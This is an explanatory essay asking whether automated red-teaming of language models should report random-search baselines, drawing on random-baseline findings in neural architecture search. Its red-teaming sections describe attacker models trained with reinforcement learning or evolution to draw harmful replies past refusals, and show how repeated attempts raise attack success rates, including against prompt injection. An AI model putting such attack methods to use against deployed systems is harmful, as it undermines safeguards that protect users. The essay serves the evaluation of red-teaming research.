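# Random-Search Baselines for Automated Red-Teaming: Should They Be Required, as in Architecture Search?

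## What is a random baseline, and what is being searched?

In neural architecture search, a program designs a neural network by choosing how many layers it has, what each layer computes and how the layers connect. In automated red-teaming, a program searches for inputs that make an AI model misbehave, so that developers can find failures before users do. The aims have little in common, but the procedure is nearly the same. In both, a program tries many candidates, scores each one and keeps the best, and researchers usually credit the result to their rule for choosing what to try next.

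A random baseline tests whether a search rule deserves credit for a result. The experimenter replaces the rule with random choice, keeps the rest of the set-up the same, and sees how good the result still is. Several groups ran this test on architecture search in 2019 and 2020 and found that elaborate rules often did little better than random choice.

### One loop in two fields

*Neural Architecture Search*, a survey by Elsken, Metzen and Hutter (2018), splits every method into a search space, a search strategy and a way of estimating performance. The search space is the set of designs the program can produce. The search strategy is the rule for choosing which design to try next. Performance estimation, or evaluation, is how a design is scored; in the simplest case, the program trains the network on one set of images and measures its accuracy on images held back from training. The program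 chooses a design, scores it and uses the score in choosing the next one, repeating these steps until the budget runs out.

Common search spaces hold anywhere from a few thousand designs to more than 10^20, according to *Neural Architecture Search*, a later survey by White, Safari and colleagues (2022). A large space isn't necessarily hard to search, because engineers usually build it around networks that already work well. This makes good designs easier to find and surprising ones less likely. So some of the skill behind a finished result may lie in how engineers designed the space.

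Red-teaming uses the same loop. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), one language model writes test questions, the model under test replies, and a classifier flags the harmful replies. The model that writes the prompts is the attacker model, the model under test is the target, and whatever decides whether an attack succeeded is the judge. A judge can be a person, a simple rule that looks for certain words, or another language model. *RedRFT* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a software benchmark for this kind of testing, uses the same chain of attacker model, target and judge.

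In these terms, the search space is the set of prompts the method can produce, the search strategy is the rule for producing the next one, and evaluation requires both the target's reply and the judge's verdict. Prior knowledge shapes the search space here too. Zheng and colleagues observed that methods that improve prompts without training an attacker model, such as random search and evolution, depend heavily on good handwritten starting prompts. If those prompts are strong, they may contribute more to a high success rate than the search does.

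### Two ways of using the scores

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains the generator of candidates to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more probable. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) used a small network, the controller, to choose the filter height, filter width and number of filters for each layer in turn. Their system built and trained each network, then computed a reward R from its accuracy on held-back images. Training adjusted the controller's parameters θ to maximise the expected reward, J(θ) = E[R], by making the choices that produced better-than-usual networks more likely. The search for an image classifier tried 12,800 designs. Perez and colleagues applied RL to a model that wrote questions for a chatbot. Before any training, this attacker model wrote 500,000 questions, and 3.7% of them drew an offensive reply. After training, first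 on the questions that had worked and then with RL, the most aggressive version drew an offensive reply more than 40% of the time. It had also become repetitive, and 78% of its questions contained the same word.

Evolutionary search keeps the good candidates in a population and alters or combines them to make more, without changing the generator. *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) began with 100 random designs. In each cycle, the program drew 25 members of the population at random, took the most accurate as the parent, usually changed one connection or operation in it, trained the resulting child and discarded the oldest member of the population. It stopped at 20,000 trained networks. In red-teaming, *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) started from 50 prompts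 and used a language model to rewrite and combine them. A prompt's fitness depended on a moderation tool's scores for the target's replies, with a penalty for refusals. Each run was limited to 2,000 evaluations.

Changing one setting turns the evolutionary search used by Real and colleagues into what they call "a type of random search". The setting is the number of population members drawn per cycle, which controls how strongly the search favours accurate parents. It was 25 in their main runs. When it is 1, the parent is a random member of the population, whatever its accuracy, and the mutations continue as before. Whether evolution is useful in this case can therefore be tested by comparing results at 1 and 25.

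### Random sampling and random search

"Random" can refer to two procedures that are easily confused. Lindauer and Hutter (2019) define both in *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search*. Random sampling draws a single design from the search space and returns it without evaluating it. Random search draws many designs, evaluates each one, and returns the best it has found when time runs out.

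Random sampling takes almost no compute, and its expected result is the average over the whole space, so it measures how good the space is before anyone searches it. If a single random draw already gives an excellent network, the people who designed the space and the training procedure deserve most of the credit. Random search draws many samples and keeps the best one, but it never learns where to look because each draw ignores the scores of the earlier ones. The gap between random search and random sampling therefore shows what selection alone achieves with a given amount of compute. Only the gap between a proposed method and random search can be credited to the method's search strategy.

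In a hypothetical search space, random networks average 94% accuracy, the best of 1,000 random networks reaches 96%, and a new algorithm that also trains 1,000 networks reaches 96.5%. A paper could truthfully report a gain of 2.5 points over an average design, but the algorithm's way of choosing candidates accounts for only half a point of that gain.

Subtracting random search's score from another method's score is a fair comparison only if both searches run under the same conditions. Lindauer and Hutter asked that random search run for as long as the methods it competes with, and preferably use the same evaluation criterion. If random search gets a tenth of the time or a cruder scoring method, the gap reflects differences in effort as well as the quality of the strategy.

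Random search can find very good designs simply by keeping the best of many samples. White and colleagues gave the rule of thumb that, with k evaluations, it can expect to find a design in the top 100/k percent of the space. In a second experiment, on language modelling, Zoph and Le's controller evaluated 15,000 designs out of roughly 6 × 10^16. The best of 15,000 uniform random draws from that space, scored accurately, should be somewhere near the top 0.007%. About four trillion better designs would still be missed, which matters a good deal only if the very best designs are far ahead of the merely excellent ones.

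Before architecture search took off, Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, had already called random search "a natural baseline" for judging adaptive methods of tuning a learning algorithm's settings. Zoph and Le compared their controller with random search, remarked that this baseline is "often very hard to surpass", and reported that the controller did better, both in its best model and in the average of its top models. Even so, Lindauer and Hutter complained three years later that many papers in the field avoided this comparison.

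A random baseline is harder to define for prompts than for architectures. Real and colleagues could make every design in their space equally likely, but nearly every random string of characters is gibberish. A red-teamer therefore has to choose a proposal distribution, which is the probability of drawing each prompt before any feedback, and that choice affects how strong the baseline is.

### What the number of attempts does to a success rate

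Architecture search gives each candidate a graded score, whereas a red-teaming attack usually just succeeds or fails. The standard summary is the attack success rate (ASR). Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that ASR generally means the share of *goals* achieved, rather than the share of attacks that succeed. A researcher takes a list of test requests that the target ought to refuse, makes one or more attempts at each, and commonly counts a request as broken if any attempt succeeds. In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) make the number of attempts explicit by defining ASR@B as the fraction of requests for which at least one of up to B calls to the target succeeds.

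With a yes-or-no score, random search turns into repeated sampling: make independent attempts and count any success. Its power is easy to work out. Suppose each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each attempt on a request independently succeeds with probability p = 0.03, the chance that all n = 50 attempts fail is 0.97^50, or about 22%. The chance of at least one success is therefore about 78%, so the attack breaks most requests without any learning, even though 97% of its attempts fail.

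| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 3% | 3% | 26% | 78% | 95% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 99% | almost 100% |

The untrained attacker model of Perez and colleagues drew offensive replies with 3.7% of its questions, which is close to the middle row. At that rate, a batch of 50 questions would contain at least one success about 85% of the time. A batch from the RL version, which succeeded with 40% of its questions, would almost certainly contain one. Training raised the success rate per question more than tenfold, but it raised the chance of any success in 50 only from about 85% to nearly 100%. Allowing many attempts makes weak methods look strong and hides real differences between methods.

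A comparison is worse when the methods get unequal allowances. Chouldechova and colleagues criticised a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2, an open model from Meta, with reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The method that scored 89% had sampled 392 replies per request and picked the most promising. The other had run a long optimisation and then sampled one reply. If each reply to a request has even a 1% chance of success, 392 replies give a 98% chance of at least one success. The two percentages therefore don't show which search strategy is better, and it might be the one that scored lower.

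The formula assumes that every request has the same p, but real requests differ. If 10 of 100 requests succeed 30% of the time and the other 90 never do, the average per attempt is still 3%, but after 50 attempts the success rate has levelled off at about 10%, far below the 78% the formula gives. Chouldechova and colleagues saw the effect of this spread when they sampled Llama 2 under different settings. The success rate for a single reply stayed around 20% across most settings. The rate of at least one success in 49 replies rose as they made the sampling more random, because more requests went from practically no chance of success to a small one.

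Published success rates for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, also rise more slowly with repeated attempts than a fixed p predicts. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a benchmark on which attacks against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time on one attempt and 20.0% of the time within 15. A fixed p would give about 38% within 15. For an older model, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred, while the formula predicts 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred. These shortfalls would arise if requests differed in difficulty or if later attempts resembled earlier ones. In either case, researchers have to run a random baseline because they can't calculate it from a one-attempt success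 rate.

Not all developers report enough to show this growth. VentureBeat compared safety documents from 2026 and found that Anthropic gave prompt-injection results for Claude Opus 4.8 at 1, 10 and 100 attempts, while OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5.

Suppose a red-teaming paper reports a 90% success rate and credits reinforcement learning. To judge the search strategy, a reader needs to know the number of attempts and what random draws from a sensible set of prompts would have achieved with the same resources, including the calls to the target used to train the attacker. Lindauer and Hutter recommend the equivalent comparison for architecture search. The question is whether red-teaming should go further and require researchers who credit their algorithm with finding an attack to show what random search finds with the same resources.

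## What did random baselines show about architecture search?

Zoph and Le compared their controller with random search in 2016 and found that the controller did better. Several later papers also reported a random baseline, but with so few attempts that beating it meant little. In 2019 three groups compared search methods with random choice more fairly, and much of the methods' reported advantage disappeared.

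Most of these experiments used two benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and Penn Treebank. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, and a network's score is the share of the 10,000 test images it labels correctly (accuracy) or wrongly (error). Penn Treebank is a collection of English text on which a network predicts each next word. The score is perplexity, where a lower value is better. A perplexity of 60 means the network's predictions are roughly as uncertain as a choice among 60 equally likely words.

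### Baselines of one, eight and twenty-four networks

Zoph and Le's system trained every candidate network and then threw away its weights, the numbers a network learns in training. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan and colleagues, 2018) cut the computation more than a thousandfold by making all the candidates share one set of weights. The resulting program, ENAS, could then score a new candidate without training it first.

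Pham and colleagues tested whether their results came from their search method, ENAS, or from the search space, but they drew only one random design from each space. On Penn Treebank, one random cell (a small block of operations from which the program builds the network) reached a perplexity of 81.2, against 55.8 for the cell ENAS found. On CIFAR-10, one random network had an error of 5.86%, against 4.23% for ENAS. In a second image space, where the program designs cells and stacks copies of them, the random network had an error of 6.77%, against 3.54% for ENAS.

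Pham and colleagues also ran a no-feedback control, which uses a method's own candidate generator with its learning switched off. They trained the shared weights on random networks and never updated the controller. The error was 8.92%, or 5.49% when they pooled the predictions of 250 random networks, and they concluded that training the controller was crucial. But these networks apparently still used the shared weights, whereas they had retrained the 4.23% network from scratch. The one random network they retrained had an error of 5.86%, so retraining probably accounts for a good part of the difference.

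One random network isn't enough to show how well random networks usually perform. Its perplexity of 81.2 looks odd beside later work, in which ten random Penn Treebank cells averaged about 60 with little spread. The gap could be due to bad luck or different training settings, but we can't tell which from a single network.

*DARTS* (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018) instead searched with gradient descent, which makes repeated small adjustments to reduce the error. Wherever the network needs an operation, the program uses a weighted blend of all the candidates. Gradient descent shifts the weights towards the operations that help, and at the end the program keeps only the operations with the largest weights. Its search space for image networks held about 10^18 designs.

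For their random baseline, Liu and colleagues drew 24 networks at random on CIFAR-10 and 8 on Penn Treebank, trained each briefly, and then fully trained the one that looked best on each benchmark. DARTS, their gradient method, beat the baseline on both, with an error of 2.76% against 3.29% on CIFAR-10 and a perplexity of 55.7 against 59.4 on Penn Treebank. They still called random search "competitive" and attributed this to the design of the search space. Two simplified versions of DARTS did worse than the random baseline on CIFAR-10, with errors of 4.16% and 3.56%.

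On CIFAR-10, the random search and the DARTS search each took about four GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day). The random search needed about four hours for each network, so it tried only about 24. DARTS used shared weights and didn't have to train candidates one by one. The half-point gap therefore reflected both a better rule for choosing networks and a way of scoring them that took less compute.

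Some comparisons from before 2019 were less favorable to random search, though the evidence was mixed. *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017) gave reinforcement learning (RL) and random search equal compute, and RL's best network was more than one percentage point more accurate on CIFAR-10 than random search's best. RL also led on the average of its top 5 and top 25 networks, though these scores came after only 20 epochs of training (an epoch is one pass through the training data). *Hierarchical Representations for Efficient Architecture Search* (2017) proposed an evolutionary method, but described a random search over 200 networks, which took an hour, as "very competitive".

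### Random search with a proper budget

Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, kept the DARTS search spaces and most of the DARTS training set-up. They tried two ways to make random search use compute more efficiently.

The first was early stopping. Their program draws networks at random and trains each for one epoch. It gives the best quarter four times as much training, then does the same with the best quarter of those, up to a limit of 300 epochs. The scores affect only which networks get more training, not which ones the program draws, so this is still random search.

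On Penn Treebank, early stopping let the program try more than 300 networks in 2 GPU-days, the same total compute that DARTS used. The winning network reached a perplexity of 56.4. The earlier random baseline, which also had a nominal budget of 2 GPU-days, tried 8 networks and reached 59.4. Better use of the same nominal budget closed about four-fifths of the perplexity gap between the earlier baseline and DARTS.

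On CIFAR-10 the program tried more than 700 networks in 9 GPU-days. The winner's error was 3.03%, averaged over ten training runs, each with a different seed (a number that fixes a program's random choices). This closed about half the gap between the old random baseline and DARTS. Some of that improvement may be due to extra compute, since the old baseline had only 4 GPU-days.

The second version used weight sharing, as ENAS and DARTS had. For each small batch of training data, the program picked a random network and updated only the shared weights that network used. It then used the finished weights to score other random networks (2,000 on Penn Treebank and 5,000 on CIFAR-10 in the best setting) and kept the best one. Li and Talwalkar repeated this four times, retrained the four winners from scratch and took the best, much as Liu and colleagues had done for DARTS.

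This version reached 55.5 on Penn Treebank in 1.25 GPU-days, slightly better than DARTS and with less compute. When Li and Talwalkar reran the whole procedure with new seeds, it reached 56.5. On CIFAR-10, the first run had an error of 2.85%, and six runs ranged from 2.85% to 3.00%.

| Method | Penn Treebank perplexity | CIFAR-10 error |
|---|---|---|
| Random search as run for the DARTS paper | 59.4 (8 networks) | 3.29% (24 networks) |
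| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 (over 300 networks) | 3.03% (over 700 networks) |
| Random search with weight sharing, first run | 55.5 | 2.85% |
| Random search with weight sharing, repeated | 56.5 (second run) | 2.92% (average of all six runs) |
| DARTS, as published | 55.7 | 2.76% |
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 55.9 | 2.78% |

The 55.5 is weak evidence that random search beats DARTS, because random search was ahead by only 0.2 and changing the seeds moved the result by a full point. On images, DARTS kept a small lead. Its rerun had an error of 2.78%, and none of the six random-search runs got below 2.85%.

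Tuning also affected the result on images. When Li and Talwalkar used the DARTS settings for random search with weight sharing, the four winning networks had an average error of 3.45%, against 2.94% for the four from their DARTS rerun. Longer training of the shared weights, a larger network and more candidates brought the average down to 3.03%. On Penn Treebank the untuned version was already level with DARTS, averaging 65.9 against 66.0 before the final long training run. The strong image result therefore took some tuning, whereas random search with early stopping needed almost none. DARTS had its own settings to choose too, and Li and Talwalkar couldn't tell how much tuning had gone into them.

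Li and Talwalkar proposed expressing such comparisons as a "multiple of random search", meaning how many times as much compute random search would need to match a new method's performance. A method with a multiple of 20 is plainly useful, while one with a multiple of 1.2 may not be worth implementing, even if it sets an accuracy record.

Li and Talwalkar also checked whether outsiders could reproduce the results of 12 papers that had introduced new search methods at three leading machine-learning conferences since 2018. Repeating a result exactly requires the search code, the code that trains and tests the final network, the random seeds and a record of any extra tuning. Six papers came with both kinds of code, but none included the seeds, so none was exactly reproducible. All but two reported only their best network, presumably from a single run of the search. Changing the seed can move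 perplexity by a full point, so single runs are not enough to rank methods that differ by half a point. Li and Talwalkar's own early-stopping result is not exactly reproducible either, because it depends on the order in which parallel training jobs finish.

### A full search against one blind draw

Li and Talwalkar let random search pick its best candidate. Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating The Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, used a random baseline without this selection step. They ran each search method with ten different seeds and trained the network it chose each time. For comparison, they drew one random network per seed and trained it for the same number of epochs (1,000 on Penn Treebank and 600 on CIFAR-10). They call this a random search policy, but it is random sampling as defined earlier, because nothing selects among the draws.

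They tested ENAS, DARTS and NAO. NAO learns to predict a network's performance from a compressed description of the network, then adjusts the description to raise the prediction. In the table below, the ± figures are standard deviations across the ten seeds. Each p-value is the probability of a difference from random sampling at least as large as the one observed if the two true averages were equal.

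| Measure | Random sampling | ENAS | DARTS | NAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank perplexity | 60.13 ± 0.65 | 59.88 ± 1.92 | 60.61 ± 2.54 | 61.99 ± 1.95 |
| p-value, Penn Treebank | – | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10 accuracy | 96.44% ± 0.19 | 96.79% ± 0.11 | 96.62% ± 0.23 | 96.86% ± 0.17 |
| p-value, CIFAR-10 | – | 0.01 | 0.20 | below 0.005 |

The perplexities come from validation text and a shorter training run, so they aren't comparable with Li and Talwalkar's test figures. Within the table, no method did detectably better than random sampling on Penn Treebank, and NAO did detectably worse. The best single cell in the language experiment, with a perplexity of 57.60, was a random one. Random cells were also more consistent, mostly scoring within a point of each other, while a single DARTS run could produce a cell much better or much worse than the average.

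On CIFAR-10, two of the methods beat random sampling, ENAS by 0.35 percentage points and NAO by 0.42. Differences of that size are unlikely to be chance. Yu and colleagues nevertheless wrote that none of the methods "significantly outperforms random sampling", apparently meaning that none beat it by much. The gains look a little better when measured as a reduction in errors. A random network mislabelled 3.56% of the images on average and ENAS 3.21%, about a tenth fewer. BayesNAS, a fourth method that they tried only on images, scored about half a percentage point below random sampling.

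The Penn Treebank result is also somewhat uncertain, because DARTS varied so much from seed to seed that ten runs could easily have missed a true advantage of about one point of perplexity. The data are consistent with DARTS being either no better than random search or slightly better but unreliable.

In the abstract of their first preprint, from February 2019, Yu and colleagues wrote that the random policy on average "outperforms" the search algorithms. In the final abstract, they wrote instead that the algorithms "perform similarly to the random policy". The later wording fits the table better, since random sampling finished second of four on text and last of four on images.

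DARTS had beaten the random baseline in its own paper but could not beat an even simpler one here. To explain the difference, Yu and colleagues pointed out that Liu and colleagues had chosen the most promising of their eight random Penn Treebank cells after 300 epochs. When Yu and colleagues trained every design in a small search space to the end, the rankings kept changing after that point, and some early leaders finished well down the list. Choosing a cell at 300 epochs may therefore be little better than choosing one at random.

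This explains why the old baseline gained so little from having eight candidates, but not why its validation perplexity (61.8) was worse than the average of ten blind draws (60.13). Even a useless selection rule should do about as well as a blind draw. Chance or details of training could account for the difference.

Other work found the same pattern. *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) found that the ENAS controller's internal state held little meaningful information about the networks it was generating, which would explain why random choice did about as well. *Neural Architecture Search in operational context* (2021), a study of remote-sensing images, kept the wiring of its best DARTS cells and chose the operations at random. After the same training, the best random cells performed about as well as the DARTS ones.

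### Eight methods on five datasets

Results from two benchmarks and a handful of methods might not generalize. Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard*, tested eight methods on five image datasets: CIFAR-10, the 100-class CIFAR-100, and smaller collections of sports scenes, indoor scenes and flowers. For each method and dataset, they ran eight searches and trained the eight resulting networks. They also drew eight random networks from that method's search space and trained them the same way.

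The methods used different search spaces and different training recipes, so comparing their raw accuracies would have been misleading. Yang and colleagues instead measured each method's relative improvement (RI) over its own random networks:

RI = 100 × (Acc_m − Acc_r) / Acc_r

Here Acc_m is the average accuracy of the networks the method found, and Acc_r is the average accuracy of the random ones. If random networks average 97.0% and searched networks average 97.3%, RI is about 0.31. A well-designed search space or a good training recipe doesn't in itself give a method a higher RI, because both raise Acc_r too.

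On CIFAR-10, seven of the eight methods had a positive RI, but the largest was 0.74. Results varied more on the other datasets. On CIFAR-100, ENAS scored −3.44 and StacNAS scored 2.87. Of the 40 combinations of method and dataset, 13 had a negative RI, meaning that the search found worse networks on average than random sampling did. PDARTS, a later variant of DARTS, was the only method with a positive RI on all five datasets. Yang and colleagues suggested that the methods' developers had tuned their settings on CIFAR-10 and that the settings didn't transfer to the other datasets.

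RI makes gains look small when accuracy is high. At 97% accuracy, an RI of 0.5 removes about a sixth of the remaining errors, which would matter to some users. With only eight runs on each side, many of the smaller scores in either direction may be noise. RI is better for showing that search wasn't reliably useful than for ranking the eight methods.

Yang and colleagues noticed that the differences between methods' random baselines were larger than the methods' improvements over those baselines. They suspected that differences in training recipes were the cause. To check, they trained eight random networks from the DARTS space on CIFAR-10 under a series of recipes. These ranged from 600 epochs with no extras to 1,500 epochs on wider networks with several tricks from recent papers, such as Cutout, which blanks out a square of each training image, and DropPath, which switches off random connections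 during training.

Switching from the simplest training recipe to the most elaborate one raised accuracy by more than 3 percentage points, while the largest gain from any search method on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 points. With the most elaborate recipe, the best of eight random networks reached 98.15%, a quarter of a point below the best published result at the time. A paper that introduced both a new search method and a better training recipe could therefore report record accuracy even if the search contributed almost nothing.

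Yang and colleagues also measured how much a search could gain by choosing well. They trained 214 random networks from the DARTS space with the standard DARTS recipe. Accuracy averaged 97.03% and ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%, so a search that always returned the best of the 214 would have beaten an average draw by only about half a percentage point. Some of that spread came from chance variation in training. When they trained 32 networks twice with different seeds, accuracy changed by 0.13 points on average and by as much as 0.39.

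### Random search and random sampling side by side

Li and Talwalkar showed that random *search* nearly matches the leading methods with about the same compute. It came within a point of perplexity on Penn Treebank and within 0.3 points of error on CIFAR-10, but it still used 1 to 10 GPU-days to choose among hundreds or thousands of networks. The other two groups showed that random *sampling* also comes close, without any search.

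The sampling result is more damaging to the search methods because it casts doubt on selection itself, as well as on clever rules for choosing the next candidate. The CIFAR-10 figures are roughly comparable because Li and Talwalkar used the same search space as Yang and colleagues, with similar training. The 214 blind draws had an average error of 2.97%. Random search with early stopping reached 3.03%, random search with weight sharing averaged 2.92% over six runs, and the DARTS rerun reached 2.78%. The two groups used different code, so gaps of a few hundredths of a point are not meaningful. Still, nine GPU-days of early-stopping search seem to have gained nothing over a blind draw, and DARTS beat the average blind draw by only about 0.2 points, or roughly 20 of the 10,000 test images.

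A search method can therefore tie with random search for two reasons. The space may contain networks that vary widely in quality, with picking the best random draw being enough to find a good one, or nearly all of its networks may be good, leaving little room for a search to improve on a random draw. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to report the average result of the random draws as well as the best.

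## Why did random sampling do so well there, and when does it lose?

Random choice came close to the best search methods mainly because engineers had built search spaces in which most networks were good. The search methods also compared these networks using a score that took little compute but often ranked them wrongly. A third explanation, from earlier work on tuning learning algorithms, is that only a few of the choices matter, but this explains less of the result. Guided search has beaten random search where the space is more varied and the score more accurate.

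### Most of the candidates were already good

A random network in these experiments is random only within rules that people wrote. In the search space from *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, for instance, each cell contains five nodes, and each node must combine exactly two earlier outputs. Xie, Kirillov and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Randomly Wired Neural Networks for Image Recognition*, pointed out that such rules allow only a small subset of possible wirings. They called the rules a strong prior, or built-in assumption about what good networks look like. On this view, engineers had already done much of the search by writing the rules.

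To test how much the rules matter, Xie and colleagues replaced them with three standard methods for generating random graphs. The first links each pair of nodes with a fixed probability. The second adds nodes one at a time and is more likely to link them to nodes that already have many links. The third, the Watts–Strogatz model, arranges the nodes in a ring, links each to its neighbours and then redirects some links at random. Every node performed the same kind of operation, so the networks differed almost entirely in their wiring. From each generator (a graph model with its settings fixed), Xie and colleagues drew five networks, trained them all and reported the average.

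They tested the networks on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Networks from the best Watts–Strogatz generator averaged 79.0% accuracy, against 77.1% for ResNet-50, a standard hand-designed network that needs about the same computation. Some of that lead may come from extra training techniques that were apparently used only on the random networks. In a smaller size class, networks from the same generator averaged 74.7%, compared with 73.1% for the DARTS network and 75.7% for the best of the evolved networks from Real and colleagues.

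Human choices shaped these random networks too, because Xie and colleagues chose the network generator by trial and error. Accuracy among networks from the same generator usually had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points, about twice the variation from retraining one ResNet-50. The differences between generators were larger. One averaged 70.7%, while the best averaged 73.8%. Choosing the generator therefore mattered much more than picking the best of its networks would have.

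Biderman and Scheirer (2020), in *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research*, read this experiment as the null model that architecture search had lacked, a result that requires no search and that any search should beat. They reported that more than three-quarters of the 144 papers citing the experiment had presented it as an example of effective architecture search. Their wider conclusion, that architecture search "by and large does not work", goes too far. When most networks in a space are good, a search has little to find, so a method that only ties with random networks there might still do well where good networks are rare.

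### The score that guided the search was unreliable

A search could benefit from even small differences between networks if it measured them accurately. ENAS, DARTS and NAO all measured them with shared weights. They train one large network that contains every candidate, and candidates that use the same operation in the same place use the same weights for it. This makes scoring fast, but the weights are a compromise among all the candidates, so the network that does best with them may not be the one that does best when trained alone.

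Yu and colleagues measured the damage by shrinking the Penn Treebank space until they could train everything in it. With two nodes and four possible operations at each, it held 2! × 4² = 32 designs. They trained each design ten times, which took most of about 5,000 GPU-hours, and treated its average as its true quality. Then they trained a set of shared weights ten times over and compared each resulting ranking with the true one, using Kendall's τ:

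τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Here C is the number of pairs of designs that both rankings put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated rankings about 0 and reversed rankings −1. Over the ten runs, τ averaged −0.004, so ranking the 32 designs with shared weights was no better than chance. The best run reached 0.28 and the worst −0.12. In a typical run, the design ranked first was really the sixth best.

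For image networks, Yu and colleagues could look up the true results. *NAS-Bench-101* (Ying, Klein and colleagues, 2019) lists the accuracies of all 423,624 designs in one search space, each trained three times on CIFAR-10. The training took over 100 years of computing time on TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips. Compared with the ranking in this table, the ranking from shared weights had a τ of 0.195 in the full space and 0.441 in the smallest version of it. A τ of 0.195 means that the two rankings agree on about 60% of pairs, while coin flips would agree on 50%.

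To check that the shared-weight scores were to blame, Yu and colleagues replaced them with accuracies from the table but kept the ENAS and NAO search rules. They ran each version ten times and took the best design it found. The last column below gives the chance that this design would beat the best of ten random ones.

| Method and score | Rank of best design (of 423,624) | Chance of beating ten random designs |
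|---|---|---|
| ENAS, shared weights | 96,939 | 7% |
| ENAS, accuracies from the table | 4,610 | 90% |
| NAO, shared weights | 19,552 | 62% |
| NAO, accuracies from the table | 3,543 | 92% |

With shared weights, ENAS did much worse than chance. NAO looked better, but its final choice always came from the pool of random designs it started with. Both methods did well with accurate scores, but the comparison favors them. Each accuracy in the table comes from a fully trained network, and random choice got only ten of these. A random search that accurately scored about 90 designs would be expected to find one as good as ENAS's best. The experiment is therefore good evidence that scoring designs with shared weights hurt the search, but weaker evidence that the methods with accurate scores beat random search given equal compute.

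Unreliable scores could also explain why Li and Talwalkar's random search with weight sharing reached an error of 2.85% on CIFAR-10, only slightly better than the 2.97% average from blind draws. But weight sharing doesn't always fail this badly. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier group found a strong correlation on CIFAR-10, using a small sample of designs and a different way of training the shared weights.

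Scores from short training runs also take little compute and have the same weakness. Ying and colleagues tried two early-stopping methods, and neither gave the speed-up that such methods often give elsewhere. They attributed this to poor agreement between the rankings after short and long training.

### A few choices may matter more than the rest

Bergstra and Bengio gave a third explanation in 2012 for a simpler problem, choosing training settings such as the learning rate. A common method then was grid search, which takes a few values for each setting and tries every combination. Suppose there are two settings and only one affects the result. A three-by-three grid uses nine trials but tests only three values of the setting that matters, while nine random trials test nine.

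Bergstra and Bengio tuned seven settings of small networks on eight image datasets. Random search with 8 trials matched or beat grids that averaged 100 trials. They estimated from a statistical model of the results that only one to four settings mattered much on any one dataset. The learning rate always mattered, but the others varied, so nobody could have designed one grid in advance that suited every dataset.

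When few settings matter, good combinations can fill a large share of the search space. On the easiest dataset, 4 or 8 random trials often did as well as far larger experiments, and Bergstra and Bengio inferred that the best region took up roughly a quarter or an eighth of the space. As with repeated sampling, the chance that n random draws hit a region filling a fraction p of the space at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is a quarter, eight draws hit it 90% of the time.

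This argument only favors random search over grid search. A method that learns from its results could find out which settings matter and concentrate on them, and Bergstra and Bengio expected that such sequential methods could improve on random search. Their closest test of this compared random search with an expert who had adjusted 32 settings step by step, with the help of grids, on a harder problem. Random search tied with the expert on four of seven datasets, did better on one and worse on two.

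### Where guided search wins

Real and colleagues ran evolution, reinforcement learning and random search on the same search space, using the same code to build, train and score networks. Each method evaluated up to 20,000 networks on CIFAR-10, and none used shared weights. Evolution beat the other two, as White and colleagues report in their survey.

Such comparisons took little compute with the NAS-Bench-101 table, because a search program could look up a network's accuracy instead of training the network. Ying and colleagues ran each of several methods 500 times. The best three, which included the evolutionary method from Real and colleagues, began to outperform random search after about 25 networks. They reached random search's final accuracy about five times faster and kept improving. That speedup is a "multiple of random search" of about 5 on Li and Talwalkar's scale.

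Some guided methods did less well. TPE, which models the settings that tend to score well, fell back to the level of random search, and RL pulled ahead early but then improved slowly. Ying and colleagues had tuned the guided methods on this benchmark wherever the software allowed, whereas random search has nothing to tune, so the guided methods' advantage over random search might be smaller on a new problem.

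In *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2019) used the same table to measure the gap as a difference in accuracy, averaging the search results over 600 runs.

| How the design was chosen | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random search, 2,000 designs | 93.66% |
| Evolution, 2,000 designs | 93.97% |
| Highest validation score among all designs | 94.18% |
| Highest test accuracy among all designs | 94.32% |

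The last row isn't a realistic target, because a search may use only validation scores (accuracy on images set aside for choosing between designs), and a score from one training run is partly luck. Evolution closed about 60% of the gap between random search and the more realistic ceiling of 94.18%, but that means it classified only about 31 more of the 10,000 test images correctly. Both methods' results had standard deviations of about 0.25 points across runs. If the results follow a bell curve, random search would beat evolution in roughly one pair of runs in five, so a paper that ran each method once could easily report the wrong winner.

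Wen and colleagues did better still with a simple method. They trained 172 random designs, fitted a model to predict a design's accuracy, and then trained only the designs with the best predictions. They needed about 220 trained networks to match what evolution achieved with 5,000. The candidates still came from random draws, so the improvement came from using feedback to choose which ones to train.

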